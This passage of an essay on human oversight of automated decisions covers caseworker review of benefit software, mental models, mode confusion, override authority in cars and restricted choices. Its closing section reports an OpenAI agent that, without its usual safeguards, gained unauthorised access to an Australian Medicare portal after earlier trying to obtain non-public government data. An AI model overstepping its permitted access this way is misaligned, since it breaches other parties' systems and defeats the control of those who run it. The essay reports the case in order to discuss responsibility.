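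Suppose the benefit software refuses 1,000 claims, of which 100 are honest, and a caseworker may overturn any refusal. The last column of the table counts a wrong refusal as ten times as bad as a wrong approval.

| Review | Honest claims approved (of 100) | Other claims approved (of 900) | Wrong decisions | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary caseworker | 50 | 90 | 140 | 590 |
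| Same caseworker, told to distrust the software | 78 | 270 | 292 | 490 |
| Caseworker who knows about the house moves | 78 | 90 | 112 | 310 |

Telling the caseworker to distrust the software changes only his bias. He approves more honest claims, but he also approves three times as many claims that he should refuse, and his d′ stays at about 1.3. If he is told about the house moves, his d′ rises to about 2, because he can then tell which high scores to doubt.

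All three caseworkers make more wrong decisions than the software would make alone. If e is the share of the software's refusals that are wrong, review reduces the number of wrong decisions only when

e × H > (1 − e) × F

With 10% errors, the hit rate must be more than nine times the false-alarm rate, and with 1% errors, more than 99 times. So as a system improves, its overseer must either get much better at telling errors from correct decisions or intervene only in the clearest cases. In the weighted column, however, every caseworker is better than none. Whether oversight is worthwhile can therefore depend on how bad each kind of error is, which accuracy figures don't measure.

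This analysis assumes that somebody can say which outputs are wrong, but people often disagree about which outputs are unfair. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses an example from Langer and colleagues in which ten men and ten women apply for a job and the system selects four men and three women for interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which is unfair by the developer's standard. But selecting one more woman would close the gap, and an overseer might reasonably see no unfairness. If the overseer lets the result stand, her hit rate depends on whose definition of unfairness we use.

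### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and both together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores.

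On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and both together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and both together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. This hypothesis fits the results, since the person made the final decision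 in more than 95% of the systems they analysed.

Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, which is discouraging for designers who hope to improve oversight with a better display. Human-AI combinations lost performance when people chose between fixed options, as a caseworker does. They did significantly better when people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image.

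These results come mostly from artificial set-ups and varied enormously between experiments. The experiments also measured things like accuracy and quality, so they don't show that human review is useless against rare but serious harms. Where the law or ethics rules out full automation, the relevant comparison is with people working alone, and it favours AI assistance.

More recent hospital evidence makes even that advantage look less certain. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which AI assistance raised adenoma detection from 36.7% to 44.7%, but her own hospital tried such software, found no significant improvement and stopped using it. In the Norwegian trial, AI raised inexperienced doctors' detection rate from 31.9% to 39.5% but made no significant difference for experienced doctors. So AI assistance may help people more when they have less experience.

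None of these clinical studies reported how often the doctors caught the software's mistakes, or how well the software would have done alone. They add to the evidence on assistance rather than oversight, so the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found remains the better guide to oversight. That pattern is not reassuring, because as systems improve, more tasks will fall into the category where adding a person made results worse.

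### When the system is better at the task

Organisations often buy an AI system because they expect it to outperform their staff, and then appoint the same staff to supervise it. Sterz and colleagues report that critics of oversight find this ironic. If overseeing meant doing the task again and comparing answers, a supervisor who was worse at the task than the system could rarely improve on its decisions, and under the matching principle she would have little authority to overrule it.

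A person can oversee a system without being better than it at the task. A nurse can't estimate a patient's weight as accurately as a scale can, but she can see that he is holding on to the wall and that the reading is therefore unsuitable, even if she can't produce a better one. Similarly, a caseworker may be worse than the software at predicting fraud in general and still see that four addresses mean something different for a claimant who has just left a women's refuge. To do this, he needs some knowledge of where the system fails, which is part of what psychologists call a mental model.

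Stopping a system requires different abilities. The overseer needs a working control, enough time to use it, and knowledge of what happens when the system stops. Pausing a batch of refusal letters overnight does little harm, but a car that brakes suddenly on a motorway may cause the accident she wanted to prevent. She needs to know that stopping is safer than continuing, but she doesn't need to know the right answer to the case.

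Asking for a second check requires even less expertise, but there must be somebody to ask. Bainbridge's operator could call a more experienced colleague, but that works only while the organisation still has such people. Someone in the organisation must therefore still be able to redo a decision, even if not every overseer can. If every caseworker in the city learns the job by approving scores, eventually nobody will be able to do the second check.

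Some designs put this separation into practice. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that propose a set of answers with a chosen probability of including the right one. If the set contains only one answer, the system adopts it automatically. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, this made the joint decisions more accurate. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes a fairness monitor that at a minimum alerts the overseer to outputs that need a closer look. Both designs save the person some searching, but she may never see an error if the wrong answer is the only one in the set or if the monitor misses it.

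People find it hard to oversee an AI system without redoing its work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave twelve people with grading experience two sets of 41 student answers that an AI model had marked. They had twenty minutes in total, or less than fifteen seconds per answer. Their job was only to check the system, but most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the model's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless or bored.

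On reflection, all four groups wanted to concentrate on certain answers, such as those with zero or full marks, where they expected more errors. One participant looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, and had a better experience than the rest of her group. Another felt guilty about taking points away. In signal-detection terms, such guilt could bias an overseer towards leaving marks that are too high.

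Participants wanted to know exactly what their role was and how the AI reached its marks. They also wanted to contribute meaningfully and talk with colleagues. When designing a better screen, one group separated detecting errors from fixing them, and two groups removed the accept-or-reject choice for each answer because it encouraged people to re-mark everything. With twelve participants and no count of the errors they caught, the workshops can't show that these designs work better. But they suggest that a screen built for grading is a poor choice when a deployer wants people to notice errors.

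The benefit office could make the same change. Instead of overturning refusals himself, the caseworker who knows about the house moves would send the doubtful ones to a colleague who has ten minutes for each. He would send 168 files out of 1,000, which would take the colleague 28 hours, compared with 167 hours to re-examine them all. A false alarm would then take ten minutes of the colleague's time rather than lead to a wrong approval, provided the colleague judges the file correctly, so the caseworker could flag more files. He would still miss 22 honest claimants, and the office would learn about them only if it also sent the colleague a random sample of the files he had not flagged.

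## Mental models: what the operator believes the system can do and who is in charge

A caseworker who knows that house moves inflate the score can pick out many wrong refusals that an equally skilled colleague without that knowledge would miss. The two have different mental models of the software. A mental model is a person's working picture of what a system does, where it fails and who is in charge of what. In 1989 the ergonomics researchers John Wilson and Andrew Rutherford summed up several definitions by saying that a user forms a representation of a system from earlier experience and current observation. In their account, this representation supplies most of the user's understanding of the system and so determines how well the user does the task.

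Donald Norman, a psychologist who popularised the idea among designers, pointed out that a designer cannot hand her model of a product to the user. The user has to build his own from what Norman called the system image, which includes the product's appearance, behaviour and manuals. In the benefit office, the system image is a number out of 100 and a page of guidance, and nobody could work out from these that the software counts house moves.

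An operator's model should cover at least five things:

- what the system can do (the software estimates a risk of fraud, but cannot establish that anybody lied)
- where it errs (it scores people who move often too high)
- which mode it is in (refusals wait for approval, or go out automatically)
- who may act (the caseworker may set a score aside himself, or needs a supervisor)
- who answers for what (checking the address history is his job, or somebody else's).

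An operator's beliefs about the last three can become false even if the software's scores stay the same. Suppose the office switches the software from giving advice to issuing refusals automatically at midnight, and a caseworker who was on holiday misses the announcement. He leaves a doubtful file for the morning, as he always has, and the software sends the refusal letter overnight.

### Control deficit and control surplus

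The software also records who is in control, sometimes in a single variable, and this can differ from what the operator believes. In what Flemisch's group call a control deficit, the driver believes the car is steering while its software is set to leave the steering to her. If each of them supplies 20% of the control the situation needs, 60% is missing. In a control surplus, the driver believes she is steering and the software is set to steer as well, so they work against each other. The group consider a surplus the milder problem in highly automated cars because it mostly annoys drivers, who can resolve it by taking more control, while a deficit can end in a crash.

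Mode confusion is pilots' term for a mistaken belief about what the automation is currently doing. It contributed to the crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 at San Francisco in July 2013, described in the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2014 accident report. The Boeing 777 was too high on its approach. The pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that made the aircraft start to climb, so he disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle normally adjusts engine power to keep the chosen speed, but this put it into a mode called HOLD, in which it no longer did so. The pilot thought it was still controlling the speed. The speed fell from a target of 137 knots to about 103, and the aircraft hit the seawall in front of the runway. Three passengers died.

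The pilots' displays showed both the word HOLD and the falling speed. The Board listed the accidental loss of automatic speed control and the crew's inadequate monitoring of the speed among the causes. The contributing factors included the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately. The false belief that the automation was controlling the speed explains why nobody expected to have to add power. It explains less well why nobody noticed the speed in time, although people check less often on something they think is being handled.

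A control deficit can also arise in an office. Suppose the developer sets the software to give claims high scores readily, because it expects caseworkers to investigate each high-scoring claim. The caseworkers, however, assume that a score above 80 already reflects a thorough analysis. Both assumptions are reasonable, but together they result in nobody investigating these claims.

### The error boundary

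To decide when to intervene, an operator needs to know not only who is in control but also the system's error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines this boundary as a function that gives, for each case, whether the system's recommendation is correct. The operator's mental model is a second function, which gives whether the operator trusts the recommendation. Operators who trust a wrong recommendation accept an error, while those who distrust a correct one waste effort or overrule a good decision.

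To study how people learn this boundary, Bansal and colleagues built a game in which workers recruited online decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI system called Marvin recommended an answer. The worker could accept it or press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, so accepting paid off only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. Because the game generated the correct labels at random, workers could not learn to recognise defects themselves, only to recognise when Marvin was wrong, for instance whenever the object was a small circle.

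The main measure was the money each worker accumulated. On average, workers' choices got closer to the best possible ones with practice. One worker's mental model was too narrow for roughly the first 45 rounds. After losing money on a small red circle, she learned to overrule Marvin on those. She then lost money on small blue circles, learned to overrule Marvin on those too, and eventually realised that the colour was irrelevant.

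Some error boundaries were harder to learn than others. Workers earned less when Marvin failed on two kinds of object (such as red squares and small circles) than when it failed on one. They also generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns. The randomness of Marvin's errors mattered most. When Marvin was wrong on 70% or 85% of the objects in the problem group and always right outside it, the share of workers making the best choice rose over time, but when it was wrong on 85% inside the group and 15% outside it, that share stayed close to half.

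Each condition had 25 workers, and Bansal and colleagues removed the worst-performing quarter to exclude people who were not trying. This probably also removed some who tried and failed, so the results may overstate how well people learn. The workers also found out after every decision whether they had been right, which the caseworker almost never does. If half the workers in the game could not cope with errors on both sides of the boundary, he has little chance of learning such a boundary from experience.

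Errors can look random to an operator even when they follow a strict rule. If the software's mistakes depended on a database field that his screen does not show, two claims that look identical to him could get a good score and a bad one, and he could not tell why. Bansal and colleagues therefore recommend that developers sometimes choose a slightly less accurate system whose errors are easier to predict. That seems right where the developer relies on a person to catch the errors, but if nobody is really checking, the office loses some accuracy without any benefit.

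### How an update can make the team worse

An operator's knowledge of the error boundary can become outdated as soon as the developer replaces the model. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients, and she continues to trust its predictions for them.

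They tested this in the same game. Workers labelled 150 objects, and after the first 75 Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For one group, the pattern of errors stayed the same. For another, it became narrower. For example, if Marvin had failed on all blue squares, it now failed only on small ones. For a third group, the update introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right. Updates without new errors improved the results, but the third group did worse than workers who had no update, because they had to learn a new boundary.

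The benefit office could have the same problem. Suppose the old software wrongly refuses 100 honest claimants, and the caseworker who knows about the house moves catches 78 of them. A new version wrongly refuses only 60, but 50 of these have irregular incomes, and he has no reason to doubt the software's refusals in those cases. Even if he catches the other ten, 50 honest claimants lose their benefit instead of 22.

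Bansal and colleagues measure how far an update avoids this with a compatibility score:

C = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

In experiments with simple models that predicted reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, increasing the training set from 200 past cases to 5,000 made every model better. But C, the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also got right, ranged from 0.76 down to 0.40. At worst, then, the new model got 60% of those cases wrong. Going from 200 cases to 5,000 is a drastic change, so routine updates may well be less disruptive.

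A high score does not guarantee a safe update either. In the doctor's case, the old system is right about 950 of 1,000 patients and the new one about 980. Even if the old system was right about all 20 patients the new one gets wrong, the score C is 930/950, or about 0.98. The errors are still dangerous because they all involve patients for whom she has stopped checking the system's answers. Bansal and colleagues call an update "locally compatible" if it introduces no errors in the cases a particular operator trusts, but a developer with thousands of customers can hardly track what each of them trusts.

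They also propose adding a penalty for new errors when training the new version. A modest penalty made the updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, while a heavy one reduced accuracy more. One variant, which trains the new model to imitate the old one's predictions, also tends to reproduce its mistakes. Repeating those mistakes would make the caseworker's job easier but disadvantage people who move house often.

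*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for a user's inability to understand how an update has changed a system's reasoning. It accepts that teams usually recover after an update, but argues that opacity can slow the recovery and lead to avoidable errors in the meantime. According to *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), earlier experiments found that users often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse, and that merely telling them about an update can help to repair trust after a failure. But users can regain trust without having an accurate model of the system. The caseworker still needs to know that the errors now affect people with irregular incomes instead of people who move house.

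### Whether explanations and experience improve the model

*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explaining a system to its operators gives them an accurate model of it. The study involved 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use one. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it worked, for example that a language model produces a list of suggestions and the program filters them. Everyone then had up to twenty minutes to write a cover letter for a customer-service job. The researchers had altered the assistant so that two of every five suggestions contained a grammar or spelling mistake.

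The explanation helped the second group understand the assistant better, but their letters contained more errors per word, as counted by Grammarly (d = 0.67, a moderate difference). They also accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they asked for suggestions, how much they edited them, or how two of the researchers rated their letters for relevance, flow and tone. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the assistant may have made people trust it too much.

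This is possible, but the evidence is weak. The result on faulty suggestions came from an exploratory analysis that did not correct for multiple comparisons, and a pilot with eight people had shown the opposite pattern. People who got the explanation also rated the assistant as easier to use, but this difference was not significant after correction. Only 42% of the group that got the explanation were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the other group. The researchers found no sign that this difference explained who accepted faulty suggestions, but they do not report the same check for errors in the finished letters, where native language could easily matter.

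The longer video also explained how the assistant produces suggestions rather than where they go wrong. Knowing that a program filters the suggestions does not help anyone find a spelling mistake, and might make the mistake seem less likely. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) instead told people how well a model performed on particular groups of cases. Across studies with 225 participants in three domains, these descriptions could significantly improve the combined results of person and AI. They helped people correct the AI's failures, as a general warning to be suspicious would have, but also helped them rely on the AI where it was more accurate than they were.

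Explaining how a system works can still be useful when the explanation lets the operator predict its failures. Rismani and colleagues cite earlier research in which drivers who understood the logic of adaptive cruise control were better at overriding it than drivers who knew only which buttons to press. If the caseworker knows that the model counts house moves, he can also work out where it errs. Knowing this would probably help him more than an hour on the mathematics of risk scores.

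Displaying the system's confidence is another common proposal, though Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant average benefit from it. One reason may be that people have trouble interpreting probabilities, as Bansal and colleagues note. Another is that a system can show high confidence when it is wrong. The benefit software might well show high confidence that a claimant with four addresses is committing fraud, because it treats each move as further evidence.

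People also form a mental model of a system by watching it succeed and fail. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. On average, those who had seen one failure bid 27 cents, those who had seen three bid 24, and those who had seen five bid 21.

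People adjusted their bids in the right direction, but only slightly. If the tool had been equally reliable on the new diagrams, a chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents to the first group and 25 cents to the last, a drop of 20 cents. Bids dropped by only 6 cents. This comparison is rough, because participants wrote their own instructions for the new diagrams and may have doubted that they could write them well.

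Anthis and colleagues had also expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones, because failing at something easy is more surprising, but the difference in bids was small and not significant. They hypothesize that people may not mind a system that fails in ways a human wouldn't, as long as they can see the pattern, as with a calculator. The average bids do not show whether anyone had learned which diagrams the tool got wrong.

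Experience can also mislead people when the task changes. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) points out that someone who has seen an AI system do well may keep high expectations of it on a substantially different task. A caseworker who has learned to trust a system's scores for single tenants might trust its scores for large families only because of that experience.

### Mutually compatible representations

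Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues set requirements for the AI system's model as well as the operator's. The second of their four properties for meaningful human control is that people and AI systems should have appropriate and mutually compatible representations of each other, their task and its context. These representations should cover the division of roles, the desired outcomes, each party's abilities and limits, and the human reasons that bear on the decision. Both sides should be able to update them when circumstances change.

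The demand therefore also applies to the system. A car that warns its driver one second before a collision is built on a false assumption about human reaction times, even if nobody wrote it down. The design of the benefit software might depend on a person reading every file, when the office allows ninety seconds for each. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want developers to check such assumptions against tested models of human behaviour. They argue that inferring people's goals from what they do is not enough, because people do not plan with perfect rationality.

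Designers must first decide what each party needs to represent. A self-driving car must track a pedestrian's position and movement, and it might also need to represent her age or intentions. In hiring, the employer and the applicants may mean different things by "teamwork" or "creativity", and the software may measure something different again. If it measures creativity by tone of voice, a manager who reads the score as a judgement of the applicant's ideas has misunderstood it, even if he knows exactly how accurate it is.

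Compatibility has no value unless the representations are also appropriate. If a caseworker and the software both treat people who move often as probable fraudsters, their models are compatible, but the caseworker will accept the software's wrong decisions and honest claimants will lose their homes. Compatibility also gives developers a goal but no threshold for how much is enough.

### Who answers for a false model

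An operator with a false model of the system may not meet the knowledge condition for blame, but it matters how he came to hold that model. Someone gave him the score, the guidance and the training, and in some cases he ignored something that would have corrected his mistake.

The developer controls much of the system image. Calling the software a "fraud detector" suggests that it finds fraud, when it only estimates a risk. Plaintiffs suing Tesla over a fatal crash made a similar complaint about the name "Autopilot", and a Florida jury found the company partly liable in 2025. Poor feedback can mislead as much as a name, for example when a screen looks the same before and after an update. The developer also chooses which errors to leave in the system. If it releases software whose errors nobody could learn to recognise, it cannot fairly count on operators to catch them.

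In the benefit office, sending the warning letter counts in the developer's favour, but the developer could also have put the warning on the screen next to the affected scores, where a manager could not have withheld it so easily.

The deployer is responsible for the information the operator gets. It decides on the training, announces changes of mode and passes on the developer's warnings. It can also tell caseworkers which of their refusals were overturned on appeal, to give them some of the feedback that the workers in Bansal's game had. The manager who kept the letter to herself is more to blame than the caseworker for his false belief.

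The operator is to blame for his own false model if he ignored a clear warning. Suppose the office explained the problem in training, the screen marks every claimant with three or more recent addresses, and he dismisses the mark without reading it. FitzPatrick would blame him, but Rosen would blame him only if he knew at the time that he ought to read it. A warning is clear only if it reached him in terms he could understand, while he still had time to act, and without dozens of irrelevant alerts around it. The Therac-25's operator saw its error messages, but they were too cryptic to count as clear warnings.

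Asking what other operators believed can help tell these cases apart. If most people with the same training and the same screen share the false belief, the training or the screen probably caused it. If only one operator holds it, his own conduct deserves a closer look. The comparison is not conclusive, since a whole office can be careless, and one person may have missed the training because his manager sent him elsewhere.

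An operator who had an accurate model cannot plead ignorance. All the participants in the cover-letter study noticed that the suggestions contained errors, yet some apparently accepted faulty ones without correcting them. A caseworker who knows about the house moves and still approves every refusal is in a similar position. He may still have the excuse that he has too little control over the decision, for example because he gets only ninety seconds per file.

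Several parties can also contribute to the same false belief, as Boeing and Asiana did in the San Francisco crash. The Board's job was to find causes rather than assign blame, so its list does not show how much blame each party deserves. The poor documentation and training limit what anyone could fairly expect the pilot to know about HOLD, but they do much less to excuse the failure to watch the airspeed, a basic duty on any approach.

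## Authority: who may decide, override and take over

A caseworker who knows where the software makes mistakes can use that knowledge only if he is allowed to act on it. In the terms of Flemisch's group, he has the authority to exercise control but not to change who exercises it.

The caseworker may approve a claim that the software scored at 87, but only the manager may switch off the scoring for people who have recently moved house, or make the office go back to deciding their claims by hand. He sees the same error several times a week and can correct it only one file at a time, while the manager could stop it with one instruction. An investigator who asks only whether the caseworker could have overridden the score will overlook the manager.

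### When a right to override costs too much to use

A person can also have formal authority that he can't use in practice. Suppose the caseworker has ninety minutes for sixty files, and writing down a reason for departing from the score takes him six minutes. He finishes on time if he accepts every recommendation, but overriding ten takes an extra hour, enough time to clear another forty files. The guidance permits all ten overrides, but he looks slow in his monthly figures, which don't record that the software was wrong.

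Requiring caseworkers to give reasons for overriding a score would help the developer find errors and make it harder for a prejudiced caseworker to overturn scores on a whim. To penalise disagreement less, the office could also ask for reasons on a random sample of accepted scores, and count each override as five files, since it takes about as long as five.

If quotas discourage nearly all overrides, the software in effect decides the claims, even though its output is officially advice. A low override rate doesn't prove this, since caseworkers would also rarely override software that was nearly always right. The office could check by giving some caseworkers more time, no longer requiring them to write reasons for overrides, and seeing whether they override more often.

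### Whether a person must have the last word

Charles Billings and other advocates of human-centred automation concluded that the human must have final authority over the machine because the human is responsible for safety (recounted in Inagaki, 2011, *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*). Traffic law has traditionally made a similar assumption about drivers.

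The inference relies on half of the matching principle, that responsibility should not exceed authority. But reducing the person's responsibility would also satisfy that half, so the principle doesn't show that the person must be in command. A better argument for the doctrine is that machines misread situations. A driver who seems to be doing something foolish may have seen something that the car's sensors missed.

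Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, accept that machines make mistakes but argue that the machine should sometimes take over anyway. In their main example, the car in front brakes hard and the driver, who is distracted, does nothing. Her car's computer can sound a warning, which leaves the decision to her, or it can apply the brakes itself. Let d be the probability that the computer recognises the danger, n the probability that it correctly registers that she is not braking, and r the probability that she brakes in time after a warning. The chance of preventing the accident is then

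with a warning: d × n × r

with automatic braking: d × n

Since r can't be more than 1, automatic braking does at least as well as a warning, and it does better if drivers sometimes ignore warnings or respond too late. With invented values of 0.95 for d, 0.99 for n and 0.6 for r, a warning prevents 56% of these accidents and automatic braking prevents 94%.

Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the computer's judgements about the traffic and about the driver fail independently. The comparison doesn't need this assumption, because both designs use the same two judgements and benefit equally when they are right. But it does depend on the car carrying out its decisions reliably, since a warning might be better if the automatic brakes often failed when the computer triggered them.

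The formulas also cover only cases where there is a real danger. The computer will sometimes wrongly detect danger in safe traffic, and Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledge that this error matters more with automatic braking than with a warning. A false warning annoys drivers and makes them distrust the system, but a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind.

Whether automatic braking lowers the expected harm therefore depends on how common each situation is. Suppose that for every 100 emergencies in which the driver does nothing, there are a million safe stretches of road, and that the computer wrongly detects a danger on one in 10,000 of them. With the values above, automatic braking prevents about 38 more accidents than warnings do but adds 99 needless brakings. It then lowers the expected harm unless a needless braking does, on average, more than about 38% as much harm as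 one of the accidents. If the computer is wrong on one stretch in 1,000, this limit falls to about 4%. The case for letting the machine take over therefore weakens, and can fail, as false alarms become more common.

The computer can reduce false alarms by waiting longer before it decides. Waiting also favours automatic braking over a warning, because a late warning leaves the driver hardly any time to respond, and the car can respond much faster.

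Drivers may also pay less attention once they know the car will brake for them, which would cause more of the emergencies the system is meant to handle. Inagaki reports that Japanese regulators had this concern, and that manufacturers therefore sold automatic emergency braking as a way to make collisions milder rather than to avoid them. He doubts that drivers would rely on it much, because they rarely see it work, gain no useful free time from a system that acts for a few seconds, and have no time to correct it if it fails. His argument is plausible, but he does not test it.

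The case for letting the computer override a driver is weaker when it blocks an action she has chosen. Inagaki and Sheridan imagine a driver who is about to change lanes while a faster car is coming up in the next one. The computer has to infer her intention early, for example from how often she glances at her side mirror, so it makes more mistakes than when it only has to check the brake pedal. It can then briefly ignore her steering, which they call hard protection, or stiffen the steering wheel so that she can still turn it with more force, which they call soft protection. Hard protection prevents the most accidents, but if the computer is wrong and the lane is free, it blocks a safe manoeuvre that soft protection would still allow with more effort.

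In driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki and two colleagues, drivers readily accepted automatic braking. They did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes, although it prevented more accidents than warnings did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they failed to do, but resent one that stops them from doing what they want. The simulated computer never made a mistake, so drivers might well like hard protection even less in a real car.

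Soft protection is a reasonable compromise because the machine may step in without asking and the driver may take control back. Even aviation, where the doctrine of final human authority has been most influential, makes similar exceptions. Some airliners warn the crew and start a countdown when the cabin loses pressure. If the pilots do not cancel it or take any other action, possibly because they are unconscious, the aircraft descends on its own.

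All these exceptions apply only when the person has too little time or cannot act. In the benefit office, a doubtful refusal can wait until the next day with little harm, so the argument does not support letting software overrule a caseworker there. It may support letting software hold back a letter he is about to send by mistake.

### Handing over control

A machine that may take control also needs rules for giving it back. Flemisch's group took part in HAVEit, a European Union research project on highly automated cars and trucks, which built test vehicles with three modes. In the lowest mode, the driver did most of the driving. In the middle mode, the car kept its speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, and in the highest, it did most of the driving. Normally, the car could suggest a change of mode, but only the driver could make it.

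The car could start a handover to the driver when it was approaching conditions it couldn't handle or when it detected that she was drowsy or distracted. It alerted her, then kept driving until it had clear signs that she had taken over: she had her hands on the wheel, was applying force to the wheel or a pedal, or had pressed the button for a lower mode. If she didn't respond to increasingly urgent alarms, the car came to a safe stop and stayed there until she took over. These transitions, which the designers called "interlocked", rule out the control deficit in which each party believes that the other is driving.

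The designers had the car hand control to the driver when she was drowsy. They did this for reasons of responsibility, presumably because she was still supposed to be supervising the car and the alert called her back to that duty. Drivers who tried the system understood and accepted these handovers. But a hand on the wheel doesn't show that the driver has looked at the traffic, so the interlock ensures that somebody has control but not that she can use it well.

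The HAVEit car could take over completely in an emergency, but to comply with the law, its designers knowingly broke their own rule and let the driver override it. If the emergency is over in a second, the driver hardly has time to consider whether to override the car. She might still jerk the wheel in panic, and after a crash somebody could point out that she had been free to intervene.

Inagaki and Sheridan later criticised an official category of automated car on similar grounds. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines "conditional driving automation" (level 3) as a system that does all the driving under certain conditions and signals the driver to take over when it reaches its limits. The driver may do other things until then. Under the 2016 definition, the system could disengage some seconds after the signal even if the driver hadn't responded, leaving nobody driving.

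Let p be the probability that she takes over in time, a the benefit if she does, b the benefit if the car instead brings itself to a stop as best it can, and c the cost of nobody being in control. The two designs then have these expected values:

car lets go after the time limit: p × a − (1 − p) × c

car keeps control until she takes over: p × a + (1 − p) × b

The second is better by (1 − p) × (b + c), which is positive even if the car stops badly, as long as a bad stop is better than having no driver. The two engineers also considered a design that lets the driver refuse. Under the 2016 definition, a driver who doubts that she can cope has no way to signal this to the car, and her silence leads to the worst outcome.

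The calculation assumes that she is equally likely to respond under both designs. She might respond more slowly if she knew that the car would stop safely anyway, which would matter if she handles emergencies better than the car does. Even so, it is hard to see why a designer would make the car give up control while it can still stop. A common reply is that a car that can always stop itself safely already counts as "high" automation, the next category up. Inagaki and Sheridan disagree because cars in that category don't need a driver who is ready to respond, and they concluded that the standard lacked a level.

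### Restricted and sham choices

Designers can also limit a person's authority by removing options. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how this affects people's sense of responsibility. Each of the 274 participants watched ten videos from a simulated delivery drone that flew itself. Thirty seconds into each video something went wrong, such as bad weather, and a sound signalled that the decision was now the participant's. Ten seconds later the screen showed six possible actions, and the participant had seven seconds to select one or reject them all. One group could select any of the six. For the other groups, a simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe and left four, two or one available.

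People who could select only one action felt less responsible for the drone's crash than those who could select from two, four or six. They also felt they had contributed less to it and known less about it, and they decided faster and more accurately. The other three groups did not differ significantly from one another in felt responsibility, accuracy or speed.

We can't infer much about people's judgement from the higher accuracy, because in the first nine rounds the AI always left the right action available, so anyone with a single option only had to accept it. Cutting six options to two didn't measurably help, which is more surprising. The AI removed the least suitable actions first, so it may have removed mainly those that people would have rejected anyway.

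The design of the tenth round also complicates the result on responsibility. Every action in that round led to a crash, so that all participants would experience at least one. People who had accepted the single option had no earlier crashes, whereas many in the other groups had already crashed the drone through their own choices, which may be partly why they felt more responsible. If participants were thinking of the tenth-round crash when they answered, those with several options felt responsible for something they couldn't have avoided.

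Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove ineffective options without reducing people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They warn that designers may also be tempted to add options that change nothing, and they agree with Sterz and colleagues that oversight based on such options is neither effective nor a basis for moral responsibility. For example, the participants could always reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because it wouldn't have saved the drone.

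A person has a real choice only if at least two of the options lead to different results and the person can find out which is better before time runs out. The caseworker's "approve" button doesn't give him a real choice if he can't tell which high scores are wrong, or if a supervisor reverses every approval above 80. In either case, the caseworker might feel guilty about a refusal he had no real opportunity to prevent, and his guilt might benefit the office.

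### Systems that can do more than they may

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, often have the opposite mismatch, with more ability than authority. The matching principle allows this, just as an office may employ people who could read a colleague's letters but aren't allowed to. But the principle rests on the assumption that each party will stay within its authority.

In June 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent was researching public medical spending at the time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament, adds that the agent had earlier tried and failed to get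 non-public data from another government body, and that it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

OpenAI could not have authorised this access, because the files belonged to somebody else. It did have authority over the agent's task, its safeguards and the monitoring of the run. In its first public statement, OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend". That may well be true, but a lack of intention excuses a company only if it also took reasonable care, which is harder to claim when it ran a capable agent without the usual safeguards. Four days after the news broke, OpenAI stated in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed government websites in unauthorised ways, and apologised.

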